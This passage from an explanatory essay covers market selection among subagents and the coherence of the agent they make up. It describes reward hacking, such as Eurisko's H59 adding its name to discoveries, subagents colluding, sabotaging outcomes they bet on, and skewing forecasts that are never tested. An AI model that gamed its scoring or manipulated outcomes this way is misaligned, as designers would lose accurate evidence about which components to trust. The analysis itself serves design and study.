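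| Believed chance of heads | Relative entropy | Rounds until the accurate bettor is 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.192 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.0201 | 229 |
| 55% | 0.0051 | 904 |
| 59% | 0.0002 | about 22,200 |

Small errors last a long time because relative entropy shrinks roughly with the square of the error. These figures are also averages, and after 229 rounds the 50% bettor still has about a 7% chance of being ahead.

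If two bettors are equally wrong, neither takes all the wealth for good. Suppose the coin is fair and they put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show that in such cases each bettor will repeatedly hold almost all the wealth, so the price keeps swinging between about 0.4 and 0.6. The average of the two beliefs, 50%, would have been exactly right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticises earlier models of market selection for losing the benefit of averaging when the most accurate bettor takes all the wealth, as in Kets and colleagues' simulation of full Kelly bets.

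### Bettors who learn

Bettors who update their beliefs can still lose to faster learners. Easley and colleagues compare two kinds of bettor. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth falls behind a fully informed bettor by only a limited factor, so it keeps a share of the wealth. A no-regret learner needs no such list and adjusts its stakes so that, per round, it eventually does about as well as the best fixed bet. Even if its total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, which computer scientists consider very good, the learner still loses almost all of its wealth to the Bayesian. For example, if the shortfall is $\tfrac12\ln T$ after $T$ rounds, the ratio of the Bayesian's wealth to the learner's grows like $\sqrt{T}$, or a hundredfold by round 10,000.

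Blume and Easley describe a similar penalty of about $\tfrac12\ln T$ for each unnecessary number a Bayesian has to estimate. If a floor is equally likely to be dirty on any day, a subagent that estimates one probability will eventually drive out one that estimates separate probabilities for weekdays and weekends, even though both learn the true probability.

The Bayesian's advantage depends on having the true hypothesis on its list. If the closest hypothesis is even slightly wrong, any no-regret learner eventually drives the Bayesian out of the market. The market price can also be slow to adjust when the world changes. If the 60% coin becomes fair after 1,000 rounds, the bettor who believed 50% all along needs nearly 1,000 more rounds to catch up, and the price stays close to 0.6 for most of that time.

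To handle such changes, Easley and colleagues add $1/t^2$ to the weight of every hypothesis after round $t$ and then rescale the weights. This keeps unlikely hypotheses from becoming negligible, so the learner can return to them quickly. In a market of Kelly bettors, where wealth shares act as these weights, the equivalent would be to give every subagent a small, shrinking allowance, much like the one in a BRIA's auction.

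### Right beliefs and wrong stakes

A trader's beliefs affect its wealth only through the bets it makes. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarizes a result that Blume and Easley proved in 1992. If all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise its expected logarithm end up with everything. If no trader maximises expected log wealth, the winners need not be those with the most accurate beliefs.

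Suppose a bettor knows that the chance of heads is 60% but puts 80% of its wealth on heads and 20% on tails. A bettor who wrongly believes the chance is 50% and splits its wealth evenly will be 100 times richer than the first after about 55 rounds. A bettor who knows the true chance but puts everything on heads does even worse, with only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds. It bets as if heads were certain, and the relative entropy of that belief is infinite.

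Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested selection in small markets of language models. Three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet for 40 rounds on a random three-bit number. One copy saw the correct value of one bit. The other two saw readings of the same bit, one wrong 10% of the time and the other 25%. In all five runs, the copy with the correct reading finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth. Kelly's rule predicts this result, since it would give that copy a lead of more than 400,000 to 1 over its closest rival.

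In other runs, two copies received identical information and should have stayed equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. Qian attributes this to the copies staking everything, so that betting differently by chance in one round could permanently ruin one of them.

### Can bold traders win by luck?

A noise trader acts on worthless information as if it were real. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary and take too much risk. In the model, these traders can earn more on average than rational investors, and can be almost certain to end up with a large share of all wealth.

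Blume and Easley's 2008 survey raises two objections. First, the noise traders in the model have no effect on prices. In a real market, as noise traders grew richer, prices would come to reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders might then profit from those mistakes. Second, the argument relies on averages over an infinitely large crowd.

Suppose many bettors each bet on their own 60% coin at even odds. Those who stake half their wealth gain 10% per round on average, while Kelly bettors, who stake a fifth, gain 4%. But after 1,000 rounds, about half of the expected wealth from staking half comes from cases where the bettor wins at least 818 times, and the chance of that is less than one in $10^{40}$. A group of 1,000 bettors who stake half would almost certainly include nobody with that many wins and would be far poorer than 1,000 Kelly bettors.

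### Patience can outweigh accuracy

Traders also consume some of their wealth. A discount factor between 0 and 1 measures how much a trader values consumption in the next round compared with the same consumption now. A trader with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.96 consumes 4% of its wealth each round and invests the rest.

Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, and found that among those with the same discount factor, the accurate ones prosper. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to traders with different discount factors. When outcomes are independent draws with fixed probabilities, as in the coin example, their result reduces to a survival index for each trader $i$:

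$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - I_i,$$

where $\beta_i$ is its discount factor and $I_i$ is the relative entropy of its beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing.

| | Patient but wrong | Impatient but accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Believed chance of heads (true chance 60%) | 50% | 60% |
| Logarithm of discount factor | −0.0101 | −0.0408 |
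| Relative entropy | 0.0201 | 0 |
| Survival index | −0.0302 | −0.0408 |

If both traders have logarithmic utility, the patient trader gains about 0.0106 per round in log wealth on the accurate trader, so it is 100 times richer after about 433 rounds. The price of a bet on heads then approaches 0.5, even though the accurate trader knew the correct probability from the start. The accurate trader would need a discount factor above about 0.970 to accumulate wealth faster than the patient one.

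The proof compares how much two traders would value a little more consumption. If $u'$ is this marginal utility, $c$ is consumption and $P$ is the probability that a trader gave to everything that has happened, then in any Pareto optimal outcome

$$\frac{u_i'(c_i)}{u_1'(c_1)} = \kappa\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_i}\right)^{t}\frac{P_1}{P_i},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm of the right-hand side grows on average by $s_1 - s_i$ per round. If trader 1 has the higher index, the ratio therefore grows without limit. Trader 1 can't consume more than the whole economy produces, so $u_1'$ can't fall to zero. Trader $i$'s marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only as its consumption approaches zero.

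The result depends on several conditions:

- **Complete markets.** Traders can bet on every possible event.
- **Bounded resources.** The total available for consumption stays between two fixed positive amounts.
- **Fear of ruin.** Each trader values extra consumption less the more it has, and values it without limit as its consumption approaches zero.
- **Open minds.** No trader gives a probability of zero to anything that can happen.

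Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether it survives. The third condition excludes traders who stake everything on one outcome. If total resources grow or shrink without limit, the shape of a trader's utility function can also determine whether it survives.

### Missing bets and short lives

Selection can fail if the market is incomplete, because an accurate trader may have no way to bet against a mistaken one. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two traders can save only by buying an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other thinks the asset triples it. The example assumes preferences under which a trader saves more when it expects a higher return, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth and the optimist saves three eighths, and the optimist's share of total wealth grows.

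Both earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows by half each period relative to the accurate trader's. If they start out equal, the accurate trader has only 1.7% of their combined wealth after ten periods. The accurate trader would bet that the asset won't triple in value, but nobody sells that bet. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but maintain that the optimist survives because the accurate trader cannot bet against it.

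Selection also takes time, and traders may not live long enough for it to work. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), old agents die and new ones replace them. Agents with the best current beliefs tend to die before they can profit, so prices reflect the views of rich agents who were right in the past. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), successful bold bets make a few agents extremely rich for a while, which can move the price well away from the average belief.

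### From traders to subagents

These theorems concern people or firms that consume goods, so applying them to the subagents of one agent is an inference. The inference is strongest for belief markets. A control auction is a very incomplete market, because a subagent that expects a rival's plan to fail usually can't bet against it. Designs that regularly replace subagents may also give selection too little time. If a typical subagent lasts 100 rounds, its wealth is weak evidence of whether it was right to put a probability at 60% instead of 55%.

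Spending wealth on control can be a form of consumption for a subagent. In the Hayek machine, buying control is an investment, because the winner can resell it. But suppose the household robot's exploring subagent wants new maps, and nobody will pay for them. It can't recover what it spends on control to go exploring, just as a trader can't recover money spent on dinner.

Suppose the robot's subagents use the same coins to bet on forecasts and to buy control, and the payments for control leave the market. The exploring subagent forecasts perfectly but spends 4% of its wealth on control each day. The cleaning subagent assigns a probability of 50% when the true probability is 60%, but spends only 1%. These are the same numbers as for the two traders, so the cleaning subagent would be 100 times richer after about 433 days. The robot's probabilities would then come mainly from its worse forecaster,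 and the cleaning subagent could outbid the exploring one at any time.

The market in this example selects for good forecasting and thrift, but it does not measure whether a new map is worth more than a clean floor. If the two subagents swapped goals but kept their beliefs and spending habits, the same subagent would still get rich, and the robot would explore instead of cleaning. A goal that requires control every day is also at a disadvantage to one that requires it once a year, however important the daily goal is.

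Thrift isn't a problem in Critch's machine, because principals don't spend their weight when the machine serves them. A market designer could get a similar effect by giving each subagent separate accounts for forecasting and control. Forecasting wealth would then depend only on how well a subagent bets, but the designer would need another way to decide how much control each goal deserves.

Limits on betting could also stop a subagent from losing all its influence through bad forecasts. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge whether human traders who disagree are better off with borrowing limits or trading costs than in a complete market. A robot's designer would have to decide whether protecting a subagent's goal this way is worth the less accurate prices that may result.

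## How can a subagent grow rich without being useful, and stay rich?

In the last example, a mediocre forecaster grew rich by spending little, but it still cleaned the floor. A parasite grows rich without improving the agent's results. Some subagents do useful work but collect far more than it is worth, because other subagents cannot bypass them or because they can influence the events they bet on. A subagent that was once the best can also keep control after a better one arrives, if the newcomer is too poor to outbid it.

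### The heuristic that listed itself as a discoverer

The best-known parasite arose in a program without a market, Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford. Eurisko searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and chip design, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide the search. Each concept and heuristic had a score called Worth, up to 1,000, which rose when it proved useful. Other things being equal, the program preferred heuristics with a higher Worth.

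Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59 did nothing useful, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984).

H59 survived because it altered Eurisko's records of the results. When those records were accurate, Eurisko could reject a bad heuristic. For example, it once loosened a successful heuristic, H12, by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version passed a preliminary relevance test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it.

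Eurisko also exploited a loophole in a war game that it won in 1981. A hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. A search that finds such loopholes in a game can also find them in its own scoring.

Lenat found it hard to prevent this kind of trick, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. He eventually added a small protected section of code that the rest of the system could not change. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler object that this works only if every heuristic that assigns value is in the protected section, which would stop a large part of the system from improving. They also predict kickbacks. If one heuristic regularly gives another a high rating, the second can gain by passing resources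 back to the first, because this gives more influence to a heuristic that rates it highly.

Their alternative is a conserved currency. Heuristics would pay for processor time and for one another's services, and each would earn royalties for its creators. A group that only rewarded its own members would run out of money, as the two useless objects that paid each other retainers did in the storage market. New money would come only from outside, for example from people paying for finished results.

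Conservation alone would not have stopped H59. Suppose a discovery earns 10 coins in royalties, which its two creators share equally. If H59 can add its name, each of the three gets 3.33 coins, so H59 profits even though the total has not changed. The market must also protect the list of creators. Miller and Drexler's proposal does this by having the creators agree in advance how to divide the royalties. Miller and Drexler acknowledge that a productive subagent may still support a useless one without detecting it, and they rely on competition to make this less common.

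### Idle rules in a paying chain

In Holland's classifier systems, a useless rule can profit by free-riding on the final reward or by joining a chain of rules at an earlier point.

In the earlier bucket brigade example, rules A, B and C acted in turn and all eventually reached a strength of 500. Suppose another rule, N, acts between B and C and only turns the robot's camera, which makes no difference to the task. C now pays N, and N pays B. Grefenstette's proof that all rules in a chain reach equal strength applies to N, so N also ends up with 500. Adding N also delays by about ten trials the credit that reaches A and B.

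A small charge for each action can remove N. If every action costs 1 coin, C can bid up to 49 for its reward of 50. N can bid only 48, because it earns 49 from C and also pays the charge. If C can act directly after B, it will outbid N. Without the charge, both would bid 50 and N would win some of the ties.

The Hayek machine's very small tax on computation works in a similar way.

### Tolls and colluding bidders

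Suppose the household robot has to go through a door to reach the kitchen, and only the door subagent can open it. Once the door is open, the cleaning subagent will pay 9 coins for control. The charging subagent has paid 4 coins for control and charged the battery. The door subagent is the only bidder for control after that, so it can offer 1 coin and keep a profit of 8. The charging subagent loses 3 coins each time and eventually goes broke, and the robot is left with a flat battery.

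Opening the door is necessary, but the door subagent gets rich mainly because it has no competitors. This is the lone-buyer problem that broke the chain of translators in Gemp and colleagues' simulation. A duplicate door subagent could solve it by pushing the price up towards 9.

The duplicates might instead collude by taking turns. In each auction, one would bid 1 coin and the other nothing, so each would earn 8 coins every other auction. Under a first-price rule, the subagent whose turn it isn't could break the agreement by bidding 1.1 coins. It would earn 7.9 coins immediately but might start a bidding war.

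A Vickrey rule makes this kind of collusion more stable. The subagent whose turn it is can bid its full value of 9 and pay nothing, because the price is the other's bid of zero. If the other breaks the agreement by outbidding it, the other has to pay 9 for something worth 9 and gains nothing. A rule that makes honest bidding the best policy for each bidder separately can help a group of bidders keep prices low.

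A designer can discourage collusion by banning payments outside the auction and training each duplicate subagent only on its own profit. If duplicates shared their profits, their best policy would be to bid low together. Even with both measures, subagents might learn from repeated auctions to take turns winning, without any communication.

Miller and Drexler leave monopoly as an open problem. Simple local rules can prevent theft in software, but recognising a monopoly requires deciding what counts as an industry and which practices are anti-competitive. Monopolies are easier to recognise inside one agent, because the designer can at least count the subagents that make serious bids in each state.

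### Profiting from sabotage

A subagent can also make money by betting on an outcome and then bringing it about. Suppose the robot has both a belief market and a control auction, and its subagents use the same coins in both. A contract that pays 1 coin if the floor is clean tonight sells for 0.8 coins. The exploring subagent sells 20 of these contracts for 16 coins in total. It then bids 9.5 coins for control, beating the cleaning subagent's bid of 9, and drives the robot away until the next day.

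The floor stays dirty, so the exploring subagent owes nothing on the contracts. It has made 6.5 coins, while the robot has lost a reward of 9. The buyers' forecast was reasonable until the exploring subagent interfered, but the market transfers their wealth to that subagent as if it had forecast better. If other subagents learn to expect such sabotage, the contracts' price will fall to partly reflect the chance of it.

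Limiting each subagent to 11 contracts would prevent this scheme, because the saboteur could earn at most 8.8 coins from its bets and would still have to pay 9.5 for control. But the limit would restrict subagents with valuable information, and several saboteurs could get around it by sharing the cost of control. The auction for hypotheses avoids the problem by offering no way to bet against an option. Another remedy, from Oesterheld and Conitzer, is to pay advisers a share of what the decision earns.

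### Forecasts that nobody tests

A subagent can also manipulate a decision without ever taking control, because a false forecast about an option the agent doesn't choose costs nothing.

Suppose the robot can clean now or charge first, and it chooses the plan with the higher forecast chance of success. It pays subagents for reducing the squared error of the chosen plan's forecast. If the current forecast is $q$ and the true chance is $p$, a subagent that corrects the forecast to $p$ expects to earn $(p-q)^2$.

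| | Charge first | Clean now |
|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 75% | 40% |
| True chance of success | 80% | 70% |
| Expected payment for an honest correction, if chosen | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Manipulator's forecast | 69% | 70% |

If a subagent knows both true chances and reports them honestly, the robot charges first and the subagent expects to earn 0.0025. If it lowers the forecast for charging first to 69% and corrects the forecast for cleaning immediately to 70%, the robot cleans immediately and the subagent expects to earn 0.09, which is 36 times as much. The robot's chance of success falls from 80% to 70%, and the robot never gets the evidence that would expose the false forecast.

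A second well-informed subagent could undo this by raising the first forecast back to 80%. The robot would then charge first, the second subagent would expect to earn about 0.012, and the manipulator would expect to lose about 0.01. But this protection fails if the manipulator is the only subagent with the information or trades last. The robot could test the neglected forecasts by occasionally choosing at random.

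### A rich incumbent and a poor newcomer

Wealth lock-in can happen without manipulation. Suppose subagents bid for control in a first-price auction in which the incumbent wins ties. The incumbent has 1,000 coins and bids 5, which is what control is worth to it. Control is worth 8 to a newcomer, but the newcomer has only 4 coins and can't bid more than it owns.

The incumbent wins the first auction, pays 5 and earns 5. It still has 1,000 coins and the newcomer still has 4, so the incumbent wins every later auction too, and the agent loses 3 coins' worth of value at every step. Baum's 1996 paper describes a market that new agents can enter if and only if they have greater expected utility than their direct competitors. This newcomer is better than its competitor but has too few coins to outbid it.

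Now suppose each subagent receives an allowance of 0.1 coins after every step.

| Step | Newcomer's wealth before bidding | Newcomer's bid | Incumbent's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Incumbent |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Incumbent |
| 11 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Incumbent |
| 12 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | Newcomer |
| 13 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 5.0 | Newcomer |

The newcomer wins at step 12, earns 8 coins and can then afford to bid its full value. The agent has lost 33 coins' worth of value because of the delay.

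The incumbent's 1,000 coins make no difference in this example, since it would also have kept the newcomer out with only 5. But the extra coins would let it overbid. By bidding 8.1, it could exclude the newcomer for about 330 steps even with the allowance, losing 3 coins per step. In the Hayek machine, an owner that outbids its rivals pays itself, so overbidding can be free.

The Hayek machine avoids the problem of poor newcomers by giving each one enough starting money to make a substantial bid. The drawback is that, once the market is running, only subagents rich enough to pay for newcomers can create them.

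Loans could achieve the same result without creating money. An investor could lend the newcomer 1.1 coins at the first step, and the newcomer could repay the loan out of a profit of 2.9. Miller and Drexler suggest that some heuristics could act as investors. But an investor would have to recognise a good newcomer before the newcomer had won anything.

### What the remedies cost

The table shows how several remedies would work in the same example. The first and third take money from the subagents, so they are forms of taxation.

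| Remedy | Result for the newcomer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of 0.1 coins per step | Goes broke after 40 steps | Removes subagents that are rarely needed |
| Allowance of 0.1 coins per step | Wins at step 12 | Also pays useless subagents |
| Tax of 1% of wealth per step, shared equally | Wins at step 2 | Gradually erases the record of past success |
| Guaranteed first trial | Wins at step 1 | Gives control to bad newcomers too |
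| Wealth cap of 10 coins | Never wins | Limits the influence of the best subagents |
| Duplicate of the incumbent | Never wins | Adds bidders and may lead to collusion |

Rent makes lock-in worse, because the incumbent could pay it for almost 10,000 steps, while the newcomer would run out of money after 40. Rent is meant to remove useless subagents, but it can also remove useful ones that haven't had a chance to act. Kwee and colleagues' rebuilt version of the Hayek machine has the same weakness. Instead of charging a flat tax, it removes subagents that have been inactive for about 100 problems. That rule would remove the newcomer, as well as a subagent that puts out fires in a house where fires are rare.

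Allowances keep such subagents alive, but they add more coins to the system as the number of subagents grows. If 1,000 subagents each receive 0.1 coins per step, the system creates 100 coins per step, far more than the 8 that the best subagent can earn. An allowance that shrinks over time, as in the auction for hypotheses, limits this inflation but makes late arrivals wait longer. If the newcomer arrived at step 1,000 and received $1/t$ coins at step $t$, it would wait about 1,700 steps before it could outbid the incumbent.

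The wealth tax redistributes existing money. In the first step, it collects about 10 coins, nearly all from the incumbent, and gives half to the newcomer. Destroying the collected coins instead would not help the newcomer catch up, because both subagents would lose the same fraction of their wealth. The tax also reduces the influence of old profits, which helps when the world changes but hurts when a subagent's long record is the best evidence of its skill.

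Guaranteed first trials work in Qi and colleagues' system because subagents can bid more than they own. The newcomer could bid 5.5 with only 4 coins, earn 8 and finish with 6.5. But suppose only one newcomer in ten is worth 8 and the rest are worth nothing. Finding the good one would take ten trials on average, and the agent would lose 45 coins' worth of value on the nine failures. The good newcomer would make up for that loss after 15 steps.

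A designer can confine these failures to training. Baum and Durdanovic found that new subagents often caused the Hayek machine to fail, so they measured its ability only on problems where no new subagents had entered. They point out that the machine can perform at this level at any time if it stops creating subagents. Qi and colleagues likewise test a frozen population, with no payments, rent or new subagents. But a robot in a changing house would have to resume trying new subagents from time to time.

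A wealth cap doesn't help the newcomer, because the incumbent needs only 5 coins to keep it out. The cap does limit overbidding, since an incumbent with at most 10 coins could afford to bid 8.1 only once before running short, unless it was paying itself. But in a belief market, a cap would also limit the wealth of an accurate forecaster, so the price would never fully reflect what the forecaster knows.

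A duplicate of the incumbent would also bid 5, so adding one changes nothing here. Duplicates help with lone buyers and with the market bubbles that Chang and colleagues studied, where there is too little competition between subagents that can already afford to bid.

### Wealth among trading language models

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) provides some evidence on how wealth spreads in a market of language models. Its 25 agents trade with one another on behalf of separate owners, so the market is between agents rather than inside one. Each agent receives tasks, such as editing documents or analysing data, and must hire another agent to do them. Every six rounds, the system removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

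Wealth was spread more evenly when the agents traded than when they did their own tasks. After 24 rounds, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same wealth and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without it. Trading also produced better work and 1.58 times as much surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of computation) per completed task.

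These results provide little evidence about lock-in, because the agents bid to be paid for work. A poor agent can win by asking for a low price, whereas the newcomer in the example had to pay more than the incumbent. The agents also started with equal wealth, and 24 rounds may be too few for a large gap to develop.

Some agents profited at others' expense. Hiring agents judged the finished work and could withhold up to half the agreed price. They underpaid for 14% of the objectively adequate work, though Liu and colleagues attribute much of the payment problem to the difficulty of judging quality. Agents with a record of paying more fully tended to end up richer. Inside a single agent, the auction can make payments automatically, which prevents this kind of underpayment.

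The experiments also tested two changes to the market, and neither raised wealth or the quality of work. When agents could see which model their trading partners used, trade between different models fell sharply. This suggests that letting bidders recognise one another can divide a market into closed groups, though it doesn't prove collusion. Replacing agents faster may prevent the rich from becoming entrenched, but when the system replaced three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate, both quality and wealth fell substantially.

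## Does a market of subagents have coherent preferences?

When wealth moves from one subagent to another, the agent's choices can change even though nothing outside the agent has changed. According to a standard argument, a capable agent would not behave like this.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has A, it will pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then has A again, but has paid three times. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes the general pattern as paying for something one could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices were coming. According to coherence arguments, any agent whose choices don't maximise the expected value of one utility function can be led to lose resources for nothing, so capable agents will have coherent preferences.

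John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. They must be complete, meaning that given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two conditions, independence and continuity, concern gambles.

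*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) points out that this theorem does not mention losing resources. Separate money-pump arguments are needed to connect violating the theorem's conditions with losing resources, and Gustafsson's arguments for the three conditions other than completeness assume that preferences are complete. An agent made of subagents that can block one another's choices naturally violates completeness.

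### Pepperoni or mushroom

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers a pizza with mushroom or pepperoni to a plain cheese pizza, and one with both toppings to one with either alone. It won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or the reverse.

Incomplete preferences differ from indifference, and Thornley gives a test to tell them apart. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone whose preferences between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album are incomplete may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

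Two subagents with vetoes would produce the pizza agent's behaviour. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and the agent accepts a swap only if neither objects. No series of swaps can take this agent in a circle and leave it worse off, because every swap it accepts leaves both subagents at least as well off. But its choice depends on its history, since it keeps whichever topping it got first.

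Wentworth shows that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each option becomes a point with one coordinate per subagent, and the agent accepts a change only if no coordinate falls. The pizza agent needs two coordinates. This is a result about behaviour, so it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences contains subagents.

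Wentworth applies this mainly to financial markets. Two markets can have the same prices and still respond differently to the same offer because wealth is distributed differently among their traders. A market also has no preference between two distributions of wealth, because the traders who would lose from a transfer would not agree to it.

### No representative agent

In economics, a "representative agent" is an imaginary consumer whose choices match the total demand of a population. According to QuantEcon's *New Lecture* (2025), when a varied population can be analysed this way is a fundamental question in macroeconomics.

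A market of subagents usually doesn't have coherent preferences, and the household robot can show why. Suppose its subagents have 100 coins in total to spend on 10 hours of its time in the coming week, at 10 coins an hour. The cleaning subagent spends 80% of its coins on cleaning and 20% on mapping, since better maps shorten its routes. The exploring subagent does the reverse.

| | Cleaning subagent has 75 coins, exploring subagent 25 | Cleaning subagent has 25 coins, exploring subagent 75 |
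|---|---|---|
| Hours of cleaning | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Hours of mapping | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Both plans cost 100 coins, so the robot could afford either one before and after a transfer of 50 coins between its subagents. It chooses the first plan before the transfer and the second plan after it. A single agent could do this only if it were indifferent between the plans. But an agent that didn't care how it used its hours would switch entirely to whichever activity became slightly cheaper, and these subagents would not.

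W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when transfers make no difference. In the form Gorman later gave the condition, the highest utility that consumer $i$ can reach with wealth $w_i$ at prices $p$ must be

$$v_i(p, w_i) = a_i(p) + b(p)\,w_i,$$

where $b(p)$ is the same for everyone. In practice, this means that everyone spends an extra coin in the same way, though their basic needs can differ.

For example, suppose the cleaning subagent first buys 2 hours of cleaning, the exploring subagent first buys 1 hour of mapping, and each then splits its remaining coins equally between the two activities. The robot cleans for 5.5 hours and maps for 4.5, whichever subagent has the 75 coins. But subagents with different goals will rarely spend their extra coins in the same way. A designer who gives one subagent the job of cleaning presumably wants it to buy more cleaning when it gets richer.

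Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, define a representative agent differently, as one whose preferences over totals match a weighted average of the population's utilities. They find that such an agent exists only if each person's utility is linear in what that person receives, which rules out logarithmic utility and most other forms economists commonly use.

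In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a more general negative result. It concerns excess demand, the amount by which total demand for each good exceeds supply. If there are at least as many traders as goods, excess demand has to meet only a few conditions:

- It changes smoothly with prices, without sudden jumps.
- It stays the same if every price doubles.
- Its total value across all goods is zero, because traders spend only what they have.

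A market's total demand can have almost any shape, even if every trader has coherent preferences. Demand for a good may rise when its price rises, and several sets of prices may balance supply and demand. In a "wide market", where subagents trade parts of the world separately, the same subagents with the same goods could therefore settle on different plans depending on where the search for prices began.

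### Coherent at one moment

Some markets behave like a single agent as long as wealth shares stay fixed. Polemarchakis and colleagues mention one such case, in which each consumer's share of total income does not depend on prices and each would buy twice as much of everything with twice the income. Neither condition is enough alone. Mantel showed that total demand can take almost any shape even if every consumer's purchases scale with income, and Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed the same for fixed income shares, even when all consumers have identical preferences.

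The robot in the table meets both conditions. When the cleaning subagent has 75 coins, the robot as a whole spends 65% of its coins on cleaning and 35% on mapping at any prices. A single agent would do the same if it maximised

$$c^{0.65}\,m^{0.35},$$

where $c$ and $m$ are the hours of cleaning and mapping. After the transfer, the exponents swap. The robot's preferences are coherent before the transfer and coherent after it, but they are different preferences.

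Such changes can waste resources. Suppose the two plans need different tools, and fetching a set uses 2% of the battery. On Monday, wealth moves to the exploring subagent and the robot fetches the mapping tools. On Tuesday, wealth moves back and the robot fetches the cleaning tools again. It now has the tools it started with and 4% less charge. Under the pizza committee's rules, the cleaning subagent would have vetoed the first swap. In a control auction, losing bidders have no veto, so Wentworth's argument that a market can't be exploited does not apply.

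Whether the robot has made a mistake depends on why the wealth moved. A single agent with one utility function might also change plans twice if Monday's evidence favoured mapping and Tuesday's favoured cleaning. Evidence also moves wealth between Kelly bettors and weight between the principals of Critch's machine. But if the exploring subagent becomes poor by spending coins on control, the robot has learned nothing about the value of maps, and its later choices differ from its earlier ones for no reason the earlier robot would have accepted.

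A belief market can also be incoherent at a single moment. For example, a logical inductor's prices are guaranteed to obey the laws of probability only in the limit.

### A contract to give up vetoes

Nate Soares argued that subagents would not leave preferences incomplete, and Wentworth then concluded that *Why Subagents?* was wrong on this point. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument using the example of two people who share a pizza and can each veto a swap.

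| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance that John will allow the first swap and David the second.

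Whether David gains from this depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that 25% of the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and 75% of the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. David would lose too much anchovy if he always gave up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising, so that the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
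|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Both always give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| John always does, David a third of the time | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.50 | 2.75 |

The last contract simply turns mushroom into pepperoni, so both gain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar improvement is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't compare either with a third. If no such three options exist, a utility function can describe the agent's preferences by giving equal values to options it has no preference between. Subagents that can make contracts therefore have a reason to keep making them until the whole agent maximises one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell add that if real markets have no representative agent, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

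The robot's subagents could use insurance as their contract. Suppose the cleaning subagent is equally likely to end up with 75 coins or 25, and it values wealth by its logarithm, as a Kelly bettor does. This gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 43.3 coins, so it would accept a certain 50 instead. If the same is true of the exploring subagent, they can agree to split their coins equally whatever happens. The robot will then always spend 5 hours on each activity.

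But wealth in an internal market also records which subagents have been useful. If the 75 coins would have gone to whichever subagent forecast better, the insurance makes the robot's preferences stable but prevents credit assignment, because the designer loses the evidence about which subagent to trust.

### Thornley's objections

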